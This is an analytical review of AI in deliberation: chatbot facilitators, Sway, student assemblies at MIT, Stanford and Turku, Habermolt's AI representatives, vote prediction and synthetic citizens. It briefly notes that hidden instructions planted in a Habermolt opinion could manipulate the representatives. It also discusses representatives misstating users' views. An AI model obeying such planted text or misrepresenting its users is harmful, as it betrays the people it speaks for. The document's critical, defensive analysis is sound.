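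But the total number of likes fell, from about 104 among the 36 instructor-only students in the log to about 31 among the 40 with the chatbot. Haqbeen and colleagues suggest that the extra posts spread students' attention more thinly, but that would explain fewer likes per post, not a lower total. They also suggest that students wrote posts instead of clicking the like button, which fits the totals better. Or perhaps the students were busy answering the chatbot and paid less attention to one another. We can't tell which explanation is right from the counts alone, because they don't show what the posts said.

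### Eighty students in eight groups

The statistical tests treat the 80 students as 80 separate pieces of evidence. In a discussion they are not separate, because one talkative student who asks ten questions gives the other nine more to answer. A common correction estimates how many independent students the sample is worth:

effective number = *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *N* is the number of students, *m* is the size of each group, and *r* measures how alike members of the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers) to 1 (identical). If *r* is 0.1, the 80 students provide about as much information as 42 independent students. Haqbeen and colleagues do not report *r*, but most people would expect posts in a shared conversation to be at least that similar.

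This matters most for the survey afterwards, in which students with the chatbot agreed more strongly that the class had made them feel more confident in the subject. A difference that large would arise by chance 3.7% of the time if the students were independent. An *r* of only 0.02 would raise that figure above the usual 5% limit. The result for posts is stronger and might remain significant after the correction. But the two halves seem to have met on different days, so any other difference between those days could have contributed to the results.

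Students can also feel confident without having learned much. The survey had one question about learning, and the students took no test. Haqbeen and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 study by Deslauriers and colleagues, in which students in more active classes learned more but felt they had learned less. A ten-question quiz on the lecture would have been more informative than the survey.

There is fairly good evidence that a chatbot can get students to post more, at least for 40 minutes. This helps students whose only classroom is a forum. Similarly, AI facilitators in the hidden-profile experiments got members to share more facts. The Afghan students were recalling the main points of a lecture, so they had no dispute for the chatbot to improve or worsen.

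### How Sway pairs students who disagree

In Sway, an instructor chooses a topic, students give their opinions, and the software tries to match each student with someone who holds a different view. The pair chat by text, live or in their own time. An AI facilitator called Guide joins every conversation to ask hard questions, point out hidden assumptions, calm things down and supply information. If a student types something unconstructive, Sway suggests a better way to make the same point, and it blocks personal attacks. The instructor receives an anonymised report on how opinions changed.

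Heterodox Academy's *Sway*, an overview from an organisation that helped to develop the platform, gives figures for 2026. More than 11,000 students at over 100 institutions have used the platform. The share of students with extreme positions fell by 23% after one 30-minute conversation, and 56% of those who started at an extreme ended with a more moderate view. These results come from over 10,000 pairs of opinions, each from one student before and after a conversation.

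Heterodox Academy does not mention a control group of similar students who gave their opinions twice without using Sway. Without that comparison, the fall of 23% shows that opinions changed but does not establish whether Sway caused the change.

The figures can be fitted together. Students were nearly five times as likely to moderate an extreme view as to harden a moderate one. If the two rates are 56% and about 11%, then roughly a quarter of the students must have started at an extreme for the overall fall to be 23%. In round numbers, for every 1,000 students:

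| | At an extreme afterwards | More moderate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 250 at an extreme before | 110 | 140 |
| 750 more moderate before | 84 | 666 |

So 140 students left the extremes and 84 others moved to them, which leaves 194 there instead of 250. That net drop of 56 students in 1,000 is still worth having if the conversation caused it, but it is much less dramatic than "56% moderated".

### Regression to the mean

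Some of these students would have changed their answers even without a conversation. Answers to opinion questions vary from day to day, and a student who has just read an infuriating article may choose the strongest option on a scale, then a milder one the next day. People whose first answer was unusually extreme for them tend to give a more ordinary one next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects any group chosen for its extreme scores.

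Random variation in students' answers could easily explain a large part of the 56%, since that figure covers only students who started at an extreme. The 23% is harder to explain this way, because random variation would move about as many students to the extremes as away from them, and the overall share at the extremes would stay the same.

The share can fall by itself, however, if the first answers influence who gets a conversation. Suppose 20 of 100 students give an extreme answer on any given day, but the next day ten of them give a milder one and ten other students take their place. Sway finds partners for all 20, because plenty of people disagree with them, but for only 40 of the 80 in the middle. One-third of the 60 matched students are then at an extreme. If an instructor asked these 60 again the next day, before any of them had a conversation, ten of the 20 and about five of the 40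 would give an extreme answer. The number would drop from 20 to 15, or by 25%.

The selection of students in this example is rather strong. If Sway finds a partner for nearly everyone, the effect would be close to zero, but Heterodox Academy's overview doesn't give the number who went unmatched. A temporary fall could also have simpler causes. For example, a student who has just had a pleasant chat with an opponent may feel rude choosing the strongest option five minutes later.

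A fair test would have some students answer twice with no conversation, some talk to a partner without Guide, and some talk to a partner with Guide. The difference between the last two groups would show the effect of the AI, which may well be smaller than the effect of meeting somebody who disagrees. Such comparisons are feasible in universities. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2025), 217 students discussed a dilemma about driverless cars in groups of three, some of which had no AI, although the AI in the other groups was a teammate rather than a facilitator.

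Sway has done more to check whether Guide takes sides. Of over 3,500 students surveyed, 87% agreed that it treated both sides with equal respect and 3% disagreed. In a separate study, more than 600 Americans of varied politics read real transcripts and saw no bias towards either side, but noticed bias when the researchers added some. These results are useful evidence that Guide doesn't favour one side. But a facilitator that nudged everyone towards the middle would also look fair to both sides, and the middle isn't always right. For example, a student who thinks schools should never use facial recognition holds an extreme position and may have excellent reasons for it.

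### MIT's student assembly

Rules about AI are an obvious subject for students to deliberate on, since many of them use AI more than the people who write the rules. The Center for Constructive Communication (CCC) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, tried this at MIT in January 2024. They describe it in *A Tech-Enhanced Student Assembly*.

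About a dozen students met for three days to decide what principles should guide departments' rules on generative AI. They had volunteered rather than being chosen by lottery. Before arguing about policy, they read material for and against AI in education, questioned a panel of experts and told one another stories about their own schooling. A recommendation needed support from at least 75% of the members. In a group of twelve, nine would have to agree, so any four could block a recommendation.

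AI played almost no part in the decision. It made personalised stickers to welcome the members. After the assembly, a master's student, Michael Wong, used AI to transcribe recordings of the small-group discussions. Wong then used GPT-4 to find the main themes and label each remark by theme. Wong's tool drew lines from the themes of early discussions to those of the final recommendations, with thicker lines for themes that members mentioned together more often.

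The map was meant to let outsiders see how the group reached its conclusions without revealing who said what, and to let members see where their own contributions went. Making it is a sensible job for AI, because a mistake in the map can't change a vote that has already taken place. The map is less reliable as a history. It shows that members discussed fairness on the first day and made a recommendation about it on the third, but not that the discussion led to the recommendation. A remark that changed everyone's mind would also get a thin line, because only one person said it.

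CCC and DemocracyNext report that members felt more trust and tolerance by the end. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only a dozen volunteers and no comparison group. The two organisations publish the recommendations but do not report that MIT changed any rule because of them. The organisers called the event exploratory, and such a small, self-selected group would have had a weak claim to decide for the whole university.

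### Stanford's deliberations on AI in schools

A larger effort began with high school students in California whose schools had given them little guidance on AI. They organised a series of deliberations with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab to find out what students and teachers across the country thought, according to the lab's *AI in Education*.

amyzqtang (2025), in *A Nationwide Deliberation on the Use of AI in High Schools*, a case study on the website Participedia, describes the student event of October 2023. It attracted 115 students, about half from a national polling panel and the rest through the organisers' own schools and contacts. They discussed 14 proposals on Stanford's online platform and rated each from 0 to 10 before and afterwards. The proposal with the most support was that schools should provide guidelines and teach students to use AI responsibly. For students who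 break the rules, they preferred a warning or a lower grade to suspension or expulsion, and they doubted that AI detectors were accurate.

The platform's automated moderator managed the discussion, but the students themselves rated a list of proposals. They did not write their own policy. Only 71 of the 115 students completed both surveys, and those who dropped out may have been the ones who cared least or enjoyed it least. No school had asked for the result or promised to act on it, and amyzqtang mentions no school that acted on it.

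Teachers had their own event in May 2024, which discussed questions such as whether schools should ban AI from their Wi-Fi. Keeping students and teachers apart lets each group speak freely. But it also means that a student who distrusts AI detectors and a teacher with 120 essays to mark don't hear from each other, and a school that wants one policy needs them to talk at some point.

In December 2025 the Stanford lab helped run a three-day event in Houston for 206 students from independent schools, with small-group discussions and a panel of experts. Close Up, a civic education organisation that co-hosted the event, published *From Classrooms to Careers* (2026), which gives the students' average support for several policies before and after the event. The report describes no role for AI in the discussions.

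| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Schools develop comprehensive AI policies | 8.72 | 9.17 |
| AI training and classes | 8.31 | 8.73 |
| Broad use of AI by students | 5.22 | 4.08 |
| Ban AI in schools | 3.02 | 2.29 |

Close Up describes the students as moving away from extremes because they rejected a ban and became more wary of broad use. But their opposition to a ban became more extreme on the rating scale. Sway's measure would presumably count that as a worse result, even though the students chose a more moderate policy. This is a good reason not to judge a discussion by how many people end up near the middle of a scale.

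These figures, like Sway's, come without a control group. No school was waiting for the results of the Houston event, or for "The STUDENTS FIRST Act", a national framework that students wrote in 2026. Education Week (2026) reports that the framework will go to a network of more than 10,000 school and district leaders, who are not required to follow it.

### The Finnish experiment on AI in higher education

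The Turku experiment improves on these cases because it randomly varied the use of AI and took place when the university was about to rewrite its rules.

The university had a general AI policy from 2023 and planned to update it in 2026. A research group at the university organised the discussions, called Student Compass. The same group had run the Finnish citizens' assembly on energy use. *Artificial Intelligence in University Studies* (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2026) describes the discussions in detail.

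The organisers invited all of the university's degree students, about 16,000 people, and 680 volunteered. In the end 470 took part, in 86 groups that met on Zoom between 7 and 16 April. Each student received €80. Every group had a trained human facilitator and about two hours to agree on three recommendations.

1. The students got to know each other and talked about the subject for 20 minutes.
2. They spent another 20 minutes working out what they needed to know, and each wrote a question.
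3. They received answers for 15 minutes. The sources were university staff with expertise in AI, and an AI agent that the organisers had built on the university's own chatbot.
4. After a break and more discussion, each student wrote at least one preliminary recommendation with a reason for it.
5. The group had 30 minutes to turn these into three joint recommendations in a shared document. It aimed for consensus and could vote as a last resort.

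The experiment described in *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, varied the use of AI in learning and, separately, in combining different viewpoints. This created four kinds of group: no AI, AI for learning only, AI for combining viewpoints only, and AI for both.

The advantage of this design is that it can show whether one tool changes the effect of the other. Suppose that students rated the quality of their recommendations out of 10, with these invented results:

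| | No AI for combining viewpoints | AI for combining viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| No AI for learning | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| AI for learning | 7.4 | 7.2 |

AI for learning raises the rating by 0.4 when students combine their viewpoints without AI, and lowers it by 0.4 when they also have AI for that step. These effects average to zero, so researchers who only compared groups with and without a learning tool might have concluded that it had no effect.

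The experiment also has a respectable number of groups. With the correction used above for the Afghan trial, and *r* at 0.1, its 470 students in 86 groups provide about as much information as 320 independent students, compared with 42 for the Afghan trial. If each arrangement has the same number of groups, that should be enough to detect an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations from either tool. A change in one tool's effect caused by the other would have to be about twice as large to show up reliably, so the experiment could miss the pattern in the example if it were small.

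### Results still to come

The effect of AI in these discussions is not yet public. Kulha and colleagues report combined results for all 86 groups and leave the results on the language model for a later publication. The research paper was due to be presented at a political science conference on 11 September 2026, according to the programme in ECPR's *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Democratic Innovations*. Its public abstract describes the design and measures but gives no findings.

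The final report includes a survey in which students rated the discussions very positively. On a scale from 0 to 10, they gave an average of 9.0 for having had enough opportunity to express their opinions, 9.4 for the facilitator's impartiality and 8.4 for the fairness of the drafting. These averages combine groups that had AI with groups that didn't, so they aren't evidence that students liked AI-assisted deliberation or that the AI made the drafting less fair. In University of Turku's *Nearly 700 students expressed interest in the Student Compass study*, one participant, Atte Leskinen, credited both the facilitation and the AI tool with helping the group reach conclusions everyone could support. All 86 groups, including those without the tool, agreed on three recommendations each, so the process can work without the AI.

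The meaning of the results will depend on two details of the set-up. The first is whether the AI agent replaced the human experts in some groups or worked alongside them. If it replaced them, the experiment tests whether a chatbot can do an expert's job. If it worked alongside them, the experiment tests whether more information helps. The second is what the language model did during the drafting. Kulha and colleagues state only that it assisted in developing the recommendations. If it pointed out overlaps between the students' proposals, the students would still have done the writing. If it wrote all three recommendations and the groups only approved them, that step would be human-in-the-loop.

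The topic also creates an unusual problem, because some of the students were using AI while deciding how much AI their university should use. A helpful answer from the agent might make a group favor AI more, and a silly one might make it favor AI less, regardless of the arguments its members had heard. The researchers can check for this by comparing recommendations from groups with and without AI, but any difference they find may not apply to discussions of topics unrelated to AI, such as parking.

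Jäske and colleagues plan to use surveys to measure knowledge, changes of attitude, trust and how participants rate the discussion and its outcome. The earlier Finnish assembly showed that members can rate a smooth text highly even when it has lost its most critical points, so surveys alone could miss such losses. Because every student first wrote a preliminary recommendation, the researchers could also count how many proposals made by only one member of a group reached the final three, with and without the language model. People who don't know which groups had AI could judge the recommendations as well.

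### Who took part in Turku

Student Compass used less random selection than its summary suggests. The organisers feared late cancellations, so they invited all 444 Finnish speakers who signed up by the first deadline and drew lots only for the remaining places, a quarter of the invitations. Randomly assigning people to AI makes the comparison between groups fair even if the participants were not selected at random, but random selection is needed for the 470 students to represent the other 15,600.

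The mix of participants was still fairly balanced between faculties, with some exceptions. The business school had 16.7% of the university's students but supplied only 9.8% of the participants, while social sciences had 10.2% and supplied 16.2%. This is probably good enough for updating guidelines, but it would be a more serious flaw if the recommendations were binding.

Teaching staff did not take part in the groups' deliberations, although rules on AI bind them too and several of the recommendations concern them. The students wanted teachers to explain at the start of each course how students may use AI, and to disclose whether they use it themselves to mark work or prepare slides. They also asked that AI never be the main or only means of assessing coursework, and that the university never accuse anyone of misconduct based on an AI detector alone. If lecturers had taken part, they might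 have agreed with all of this or explained why some of it is difficult.

### What the university did with the recommendations

The groups produced 258 recommendations, which the researchers condensed into six messages: clear guidelines, training, openness about AI use, protection of students' own thinking, good AI tools from the university, and responsible use. They also gave the university the original 258, so its AI working group can still find any point the summary lost.

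The University of Turku's *Clear guidelines and training on the use of AI* reports on the handover of the recommendations to management on 27 May 2026. Vice Rector Tapio Salakoski praised them and was pleased that they closely matched what the university was already doing. The announcement included no rule changes.

The students' recommendations matched the university's existing plans, so it is difficult to tell whether the recommendations had any influence. The match may not be a coincidence, because members of the AI working group, which develops the university's AI policy, also served as the experts who answered the groups' questions. They knew the subject and were probably the obvious people to ask, but students who learn about the options from the people drafting the policy may well recommend something close to the draft. One or two outside experts would have made the agreement more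 convincing. An experiment that varies only the AI will not detect steering by the experts.

Kulha and colleagues write that the convener of such a process must respond to the recommendations by explaining what it will do about them or why it will do nothing. When the new guidelines appear, the university could do this in a page or two by listing the six messages and the rule, if any, that each one changed. Some proposals are specific enough to check, such as a traffic-light system that shows how much AI each course allows, or a right to study without generative AI unless the course is about it.

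There is already one small sign of influence. Elina Toivanen, a member of the working group, noticed from the recommendations that students did not know enough about the AI tools the university offered, and concluded that the university should tell them more.

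## AI that speaks in place of participants

Most people never take part in a deliberation, even when invited. In both Turku and Esch, only about one in 20 of those invited signed up. An AI representative is a model that states opinions or votes in place of a particular person, so that the person has some say without spending time on the deliberation. Unlike software that summarises comments, which needs people to write them first, a representative can contribute to a discussion its user has never heard of.

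### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website where AI representatives deliberate for their users. When its developers published the paper *Habermolt* in May 2026, the site had 159 representatives, which had written 2,404 opinions in 140 deliberations.

1. The representative chats with its user and saves what it learns about the user's values in a "memory", a text document that it draws on in every deliberation.
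2. The user chooses how often the representative looks for new deliberations. Each time, it joins those where it judges that its memory is good enough to represent the user. The user doesn't have to be there, or even know. Users can also pick a deliberation themselves, and the representative then interviews them about that topic first.
3. The representative writes an opinion of two to four sentences. Its instructions require a clear position in the first sentence and forbid phrases like "on the other hand". If the memory gives no clear signal, it should say that it has no clear position.
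4. It reads all the opinions and can propose a statement for the whole group if it finds an important position missing.
5. It ranks all the proposed statements. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as the Habermas Machine does, and the winner becomes the group's consensus statement.

The representatives read one another's opinions and rank statements, but never argue with one another. Deliberations have no rounds and no fixed end. When a representative adds a new statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their representatives next check the site, so the consensus can change even when no users are online.

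Habermolt users can edit the memory, the opinions, the rankings and any statement their representative wrote. They can also ask for a rewrite or withdraw an opinion, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows each user the recent action that another model picked as most likely to misrepresent them. Users formally have more control than members of a Habermas Machine group, but their Habermolt opinions count unless they object, whereas a Habermas Machine group does nothing until its members write and vote.

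### What Habermolt's tests found

The developers first checked whether opinions in the same deliberation sounded alike, using a similarity score that equals 1 for identical texts. Opinions that representatives wrote from memory alone averaged 0.745, and those that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Longer memories did not make opinions more distinctive. Opinions probably sounded alike because the model fills gaps in its knowledge of the user with its own usual answer. However, only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who agree to an interview may have more unusual views anyway.

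The second test compared Habermolt's method for reaching a consensus statement with nine others, using ten deliberations. Habermolt's statements were rated the most representative, but two judges gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. Polis and the Habermas Machine have the same problem with platitudes. The judges were also language models, working from the representatives' profiles and opinions, and no user said whether a statement represented them.

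The third test measured how often people correct their representatives. Of 91 users whose representatives had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked at the opinions than that they were all satisfied, since the average representative had written about 15 opinions and the weekly email shows only one action.

Users who did complain often had good reasons. Some softened claims that were too strong, for example by changing AI as "essential infrastructure" to "supporting infrastructure". One could not understand the opinion written in their name. Another pointed out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The rewrite conceded this but still argued for a world government, so the user gave up. Even a successful correction to the memory affects only future opinions. The user has to find and fix each old one, which takes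 longer the more the representative has written.

### Predicting a citizen's votes

A simpler kind of representative predicts how a person would vote. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested this in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, using data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. On a website, 267 volunteers chose between pairs drawn from 67 policies, most of which came from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. The main reason for wanting a prediction is that nobody has time to judge all 2,211 possible pairs. The average volunteer judged about 33.

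The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models were usually more accurate than a rule that left-wing people always choose Lula's policies and right-wing people always choose Bolsonaro's. They could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, where that rule doesn't help.

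But the models had only these characteristics for each new person, so they would predict the same vote for two people with the same profile. The study therefore tested predictions about types of people more than about individuals. The predictions were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

AI representatives can change the result of a vote if they are more accurate for one side than the other. Suppose 520 of 1,000 parents favour allowing chatbots for homework and 480 oppose it. If the representatives vote correctly for 75% of parents on each side, they cast 510 votes in favour (390 for supporters and 120 wrongly for opponents), and the proposal passes. If they vote correctly for 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, they cast 460 votes in favour (364 and 96), and it fails, although their average accuracy is still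 about 75%.

The predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. With choices from only 5% of the volunteers, adding predictions raised the R² with the full group's preferences from about 30% to about 75%, where 100% is a perfect match. The benefit disappeared once the sample included about 30% of the volunteers. This suggests that predictions can help when an opinion poll has too few respondents, but it doesn't justify using them to cast anyone's vote.

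These models are old, but newer ones with more personal data may not do much better. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built representatives from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and their representatives 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the representatives scored 0.748, compared with 0.746 for representatives given only 14 demographic facts and 0.629 for random answers. The extra detail raised the correlation between people's answers and their representatives' answers only from 0.145 to 0.197.

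*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly found that language models were good at predicting which questions get high or low answers on average. But in one large dataset, their predictions accounted for only 4.4% of the variation in how individuals differed from the average.

Interviews may work better than questionnaires. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites work by Park and colleagues, whose interview-based representatives scored 0.83 on a standard American social survey, against 0.74 for ones based only on demographics. The scores allow for people not always giving the same answer twice. Peng and colleagues point out that the data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the two-hour interviews overlapped with the survey questions. If the result holds, a casual chat on Habermolt may be too short.

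### Synthetic populations

In a synthetic population, a model plays several hundred invented citizens who don't represent particular people. An organiser asks these citizens questions or lets them debate. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six recent models and 640 invented South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region.

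The invented citizens answered eight policy questions from national surveys. Within demographic groups, their answers differed from those of real Koreans by an average of 29 percentage points. They also agreed with one another far more than real respondents did. On one question about work and family, all of them chose a position that only 61% of real respondents had chosen. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the invented groups differed in the same direction only 49 times.

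Jang and colleagues then put the invented citizens in groups of six for three rounds of debate. The citizens gave reasons, replied to one another and often changed sides, so the transcripts looked like deliberation. But when the researchers repeated the exercise without showing the citizens what the others had said, the groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion in five of the six models. Much of the apparent persuasion therefore did not come from the other citizens' arguments.

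The researchers also built simulated citizens from the records of 498 people surveyed before a 2017 deliberative poll about two nuclear reactors. The simulation reproduced neither the real panel's starting opinions nor how those opinions changed. A town that used such a simulation to predict what its residents would decide could be badly misled.

### Why someone might still use them

Supporters can reply that most people would otherwise not be heard. Elected politicians already decide on behalf of absent people, and voters have to accept a candidate's whole programme even if they like only half of it. An AI representative that is right three times out of four might serve a nurse on night shifts better than a consultation the nurse never hears about. This argument is serious, but it depends on the errors being spread fairly, which they were not in Brazil.

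Simulation is easier to justify when it helps prepare a real deliberation. Jang and colleagues found that their simulated citizens nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave during a debate, and most gave reasons for both sides. The school writing an AI policy could run such a debate before its assembly meets to check whether the briefing omits an argument. A new facilitator could practise on a simulated table where one member keeps interrupting. If the simulation is unrealistic, the school has lost an hour, and the real members can still raise whatever it left out.

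*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) would restrict these uses further. It argues that people should simulate a population only with that population's participation, should not treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical result, and should be accountable for any simulation they run. For the school, this might mean asking some dyslexic students to read and correct what the simulated dyslexic student said. That seems right, but if those students are already involved, it may be simpler to ask them what they think.

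### Deliberation as practice

In DemocracyNext's July 2026 paper, Chwalisz and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate representative. They argue that an assembly is valuable partly because it trains its members to examine their own views, weigh evidence, listen, tolerate conflict, reach a shared judgment, imagine alternatives and guide a discussion. The paper calls these capacities "deliberative muscles" because they weaken without use. A synthetic population might produce a recommendation in minutes, but this would not make citizens any better at making later decisions.

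Chwalisz and colleagues also argue that the recommendation itself would be worse. When people deliberate, they learn why others object and use those objections to improve a proposal, so it can end up better than an average of the opinions they arrived with. In Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion, members heard from people whose lives the law had affected. Chwalisz and colleagues doubt that a model's imitation of such testimony could have had the same effect.

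The paper applies Krakauer's test to particular tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill without it, and competitive if the skill declines. People who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. A calculator may weaken mental arithmetic, but the paper notes that it can also free people to learn harder mathematics, so a competitive tool is not always bad.

One could measure the distinction by letting people use a tool for a while, taking it away, and comparing them with similar people who never had it. Chwalisz and colleagues concede that many technologies have not been tested this way, so their verdicts on particular tools are predictions.

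### Translation, summaries and speaking for someone

The paper treats translation as having almost no drawbacks. A resident of Esch who follows French speakers through translation software for six weekends won't be able to speak French once the software is taken away. But the resident will have spent those weekends listening to neighbours and answering them, which would have been impossible without it. To apply the test, someone must first specify which skill matters. Translation is complementary to deliberating, but it could be competitive with learning French, since the resident had less reason to learn the language.

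First-pass summaries are harder to judge. Suppose an assembly that has always received summaries of public comments one day gets 100 raw comments instead. Members who had accepted the summaries without checking them would probably be worse at sorting the comments than members who had always sorted comments themselves. Members who had checked and corrected each summary, as in Esch, would have had some practice. This is one reason to prefer the kind of first draft that Chwalisz and colleagues accept, one that the group revises itself.

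AI that speaks for people is the clearest case of help that gives them no practice at doing the task themselves. If their AI representative disappears, they have to form a view, explain it to someone who disagrees and perhaps change it. Gudiño-Rosero, who also worked on the Brazilian study, has a similar worry in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which is that people who trust their representatives may stop trying to understand what they are voting for.

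How much practice a person loses by sending an AI representative depends on whether they would otherwise have taken part. The nurse who would have skipped the consultation loses none, but a resident who used to attend meetings and now stays at home loses a lot. Representatives would do the most damage if they mainly attracted people who already take part, and Habermolt's first users may well be such people, since they signed up for an experimental deliberation site.

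The interview that trains a representative could even be complementary, because it makes people put their views into words. In Japan, assembly members have used a tool called Cartographer, which asks each of them what they think and what they don't yet understand. The members at each table then look at the answers together before starting their discussion. The questions resemble those in a Habermolt interview, but the members then speak for themselves. Shutaro Aoyama, one of Cartographer's developers, warns that such a tool can turn into "ventriloquism with good UX" if it gives people a neat opinion that they mistake for their own.

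### What happens to skills after AI help

Chwalisz and colleagues cite some experimental evidence that skills do suffer. The best of it comes from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports three randomised online experiments with 1,222 participants in total. Some participants worked through a set of problems with GPT-5, which already had the solutions, and others worked without it. Then the researchers removed the AI without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone.

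| Results on the last three problems | Correct, after AI help | Correct, no AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so more of them stayed in than weak participants without AI. The second experiment fixed this with a test beforehand, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping in the second experiment could be due to chance.

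How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of participants with access to the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and they got 65% of the final problems right. Those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them might explain the gap.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a longer trial with similar results, which Bastani and colleagues ran with about 1,000 high-school students. Compared with the others, students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse in an exam without it. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the tutor designed to guide students reduced this harm.

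The other studies that Chwalisz and colleagues cite are weaker or less direct. Liu and colleagues describe Kosmyna's study of essay writing as small and Lee's survey of office workers as correlational. Liu and colleagues' own experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately, so they can't show whether the effect lasts an hour or builds over years. Participants also got the same pay however they answered. Some may have just been annoyed that the easy option was gone, without having lost any skill.

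Liu and colleagues tested people who worked alone on questions with right answers, such as fraction problems. Unlike members of a citizens' assembly, they didn't have to listen to an opponent or give way. The results probably apply best to the parts of deliberation that people do alone, such as reading the briefing and working out what they think. Having a chatbot summarize every briefing is close to asking it for the answers.

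These experiments provide almost no evidence about skills that exist only between people, such as noticing that a neighbour is upset or finding a compromise. A group might cope better than an individual, because one member who has read the evidence can inform the rest, or it might do worse, if everyone assumes somebody else has read it. People can also avoid practice without any AI. A quiet member may leave the thinking to two confident ones, and Chwalisz and colleagues admit that a human facilitator who does all the facilitating can leave a group no better at running its own discussions.

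The claim that AI representatives weaken a public's ability to deliberate is plausible, but it will remain unproven until someone tests it directly. One such test would follow student groups that discuss a new issue every week for a term. Half the students would send AI representatives to most of the meetings, and the other half would attend in person. At the end, everyone would attend one meeting without AI, and observers who didn't know which students had used representatives would rate how well each student listened, gave reasons and dealt with objections.

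### Whether a representative fits either design

In Habermolt, AI representatives write the opinions, propose the statements and rank them. Almost nothing would be left of the site without the AI, so it is not an AI-in-the-loop design. It looks more like a human-in-the-loop design, since users can inspect and correct everything done in their name, and that description is fair for the eight users who revised an opinion.

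For most of the others, it probably isn't, because having the right to object to an opinion doesn't mean a user has read it. In the error model for human review, a reviewer who never opens the draft fixes none of the errors, so a system where nobody looks is automated, with an option to intervene. A user who reads an opinion and leaves it alone has approved it, but no one can tell from Habermolt's figures whether a user did this or deleted the email.

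Habermolt could become human-in-the-loop by counting an opinion only after its user approves it. Participation would then depend on people's attention again, so the site would lose much of its scale, and many users would probably approve without reading because of automation bias. A reasonable compromise might be to require approval only for decisions with real consequences and to have the representative abstain if its user doesn't reply. Gudiño-Rosero argues that people need more than a final approval step, including control over how their representatives are built and how others use the results. The site also needs protection against manipulation, because each representative reads every opinion before proposing a statement, and a malicious user could hide instructions to the models in an opinion.

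Vote predictions and synthetic populations fit neither design when they replace people, because the people they imitate may not know about it and so can't correct the results. An assembly that uses a simulated debate to improve its briefing is still AI-in-the-loop, because its members then deliberate and decide themselves. But if a council uses a model to simulate the views of 640 residents on closing a street, it should publish the result as a model's forecast and state that it consulted no residents.

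## Who makes the final decision and whether people accept it

A council that simulates its residents gives them no control. If a council brings real residents together, gives them AI tools and then announces that the people have decided, it is harder to judge how much control the residents had. They may have controlled very little, even if they talked and voted freely and no machine cast a vote.

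### Three powers

Being in charge of a collective decision involves three powers: setting the question, controlling the tool and acting on the result. Whoever sets the question decides what the group will discuss and which options it starts from. Whoever controls the tool chooses the model and its data, writes its instructions, and can change or remove it. Whoever acts on the result turns it into a law, budget or rule, or does nothing with it.

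Suppose a town invites 40 residents to discuss a dangerous street and vote on three layouts the council has already picked. A company supplies the AI facilitator and keeps its instructions secret. The council treats the winning layout as advice. This process is AI-in-the-loop, and the council can truthfully say that residents chose a layout, but the residents did not control the options, the AI's instructions or the final decision.

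*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) uses Courant's term "tamed consultation" for assemblies that lend symbolic approval to decisions somebody has already made. It also uses Sloane and colleagues' term "illusion of influence" for cases where people interact with an AI tool but can't see how their contributions affect the outcome.

A group doesn't need all three powers to have influence. A trial jury doesn't choose the charge, but its verdict matters because the court has to act on it. Control of the tool is the easiest of the three powers to overlook. Instructing the tool to find common ground would produce a different summary of the same discussion than instructing it to list remaining disagreements, and members who never see the instruction can't object to it.

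### Taiwan's online assembly of March 2024

Taiwan's assembly is probably the best-known case of a government crediting citizens, assisted by AI, with shaping a law. Tang, the minister responsible at the time, says the people "have drawn the red line together". This is a participant's account, and official sources support only part of it.

The most complete official record is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *“Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity” Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers, and 1,760 people (less than 1%) gave valid replies. A university team chose participants from these respondents to match the population by gender, age and region, and separately recruited some people from digital industries. The 447 members met on 23 March 2024.

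About 88% of the members had a college degree, and about 93% needed a computer or the internet for their work, although the organisers had aimed for 54%. People who rarely use computers may be easier to deceive with a faked video, and few of them took part. Tang's description of the members as "statistically the same as the wider polity" may be roughly true of gender, age and region, but not of education or computer use.

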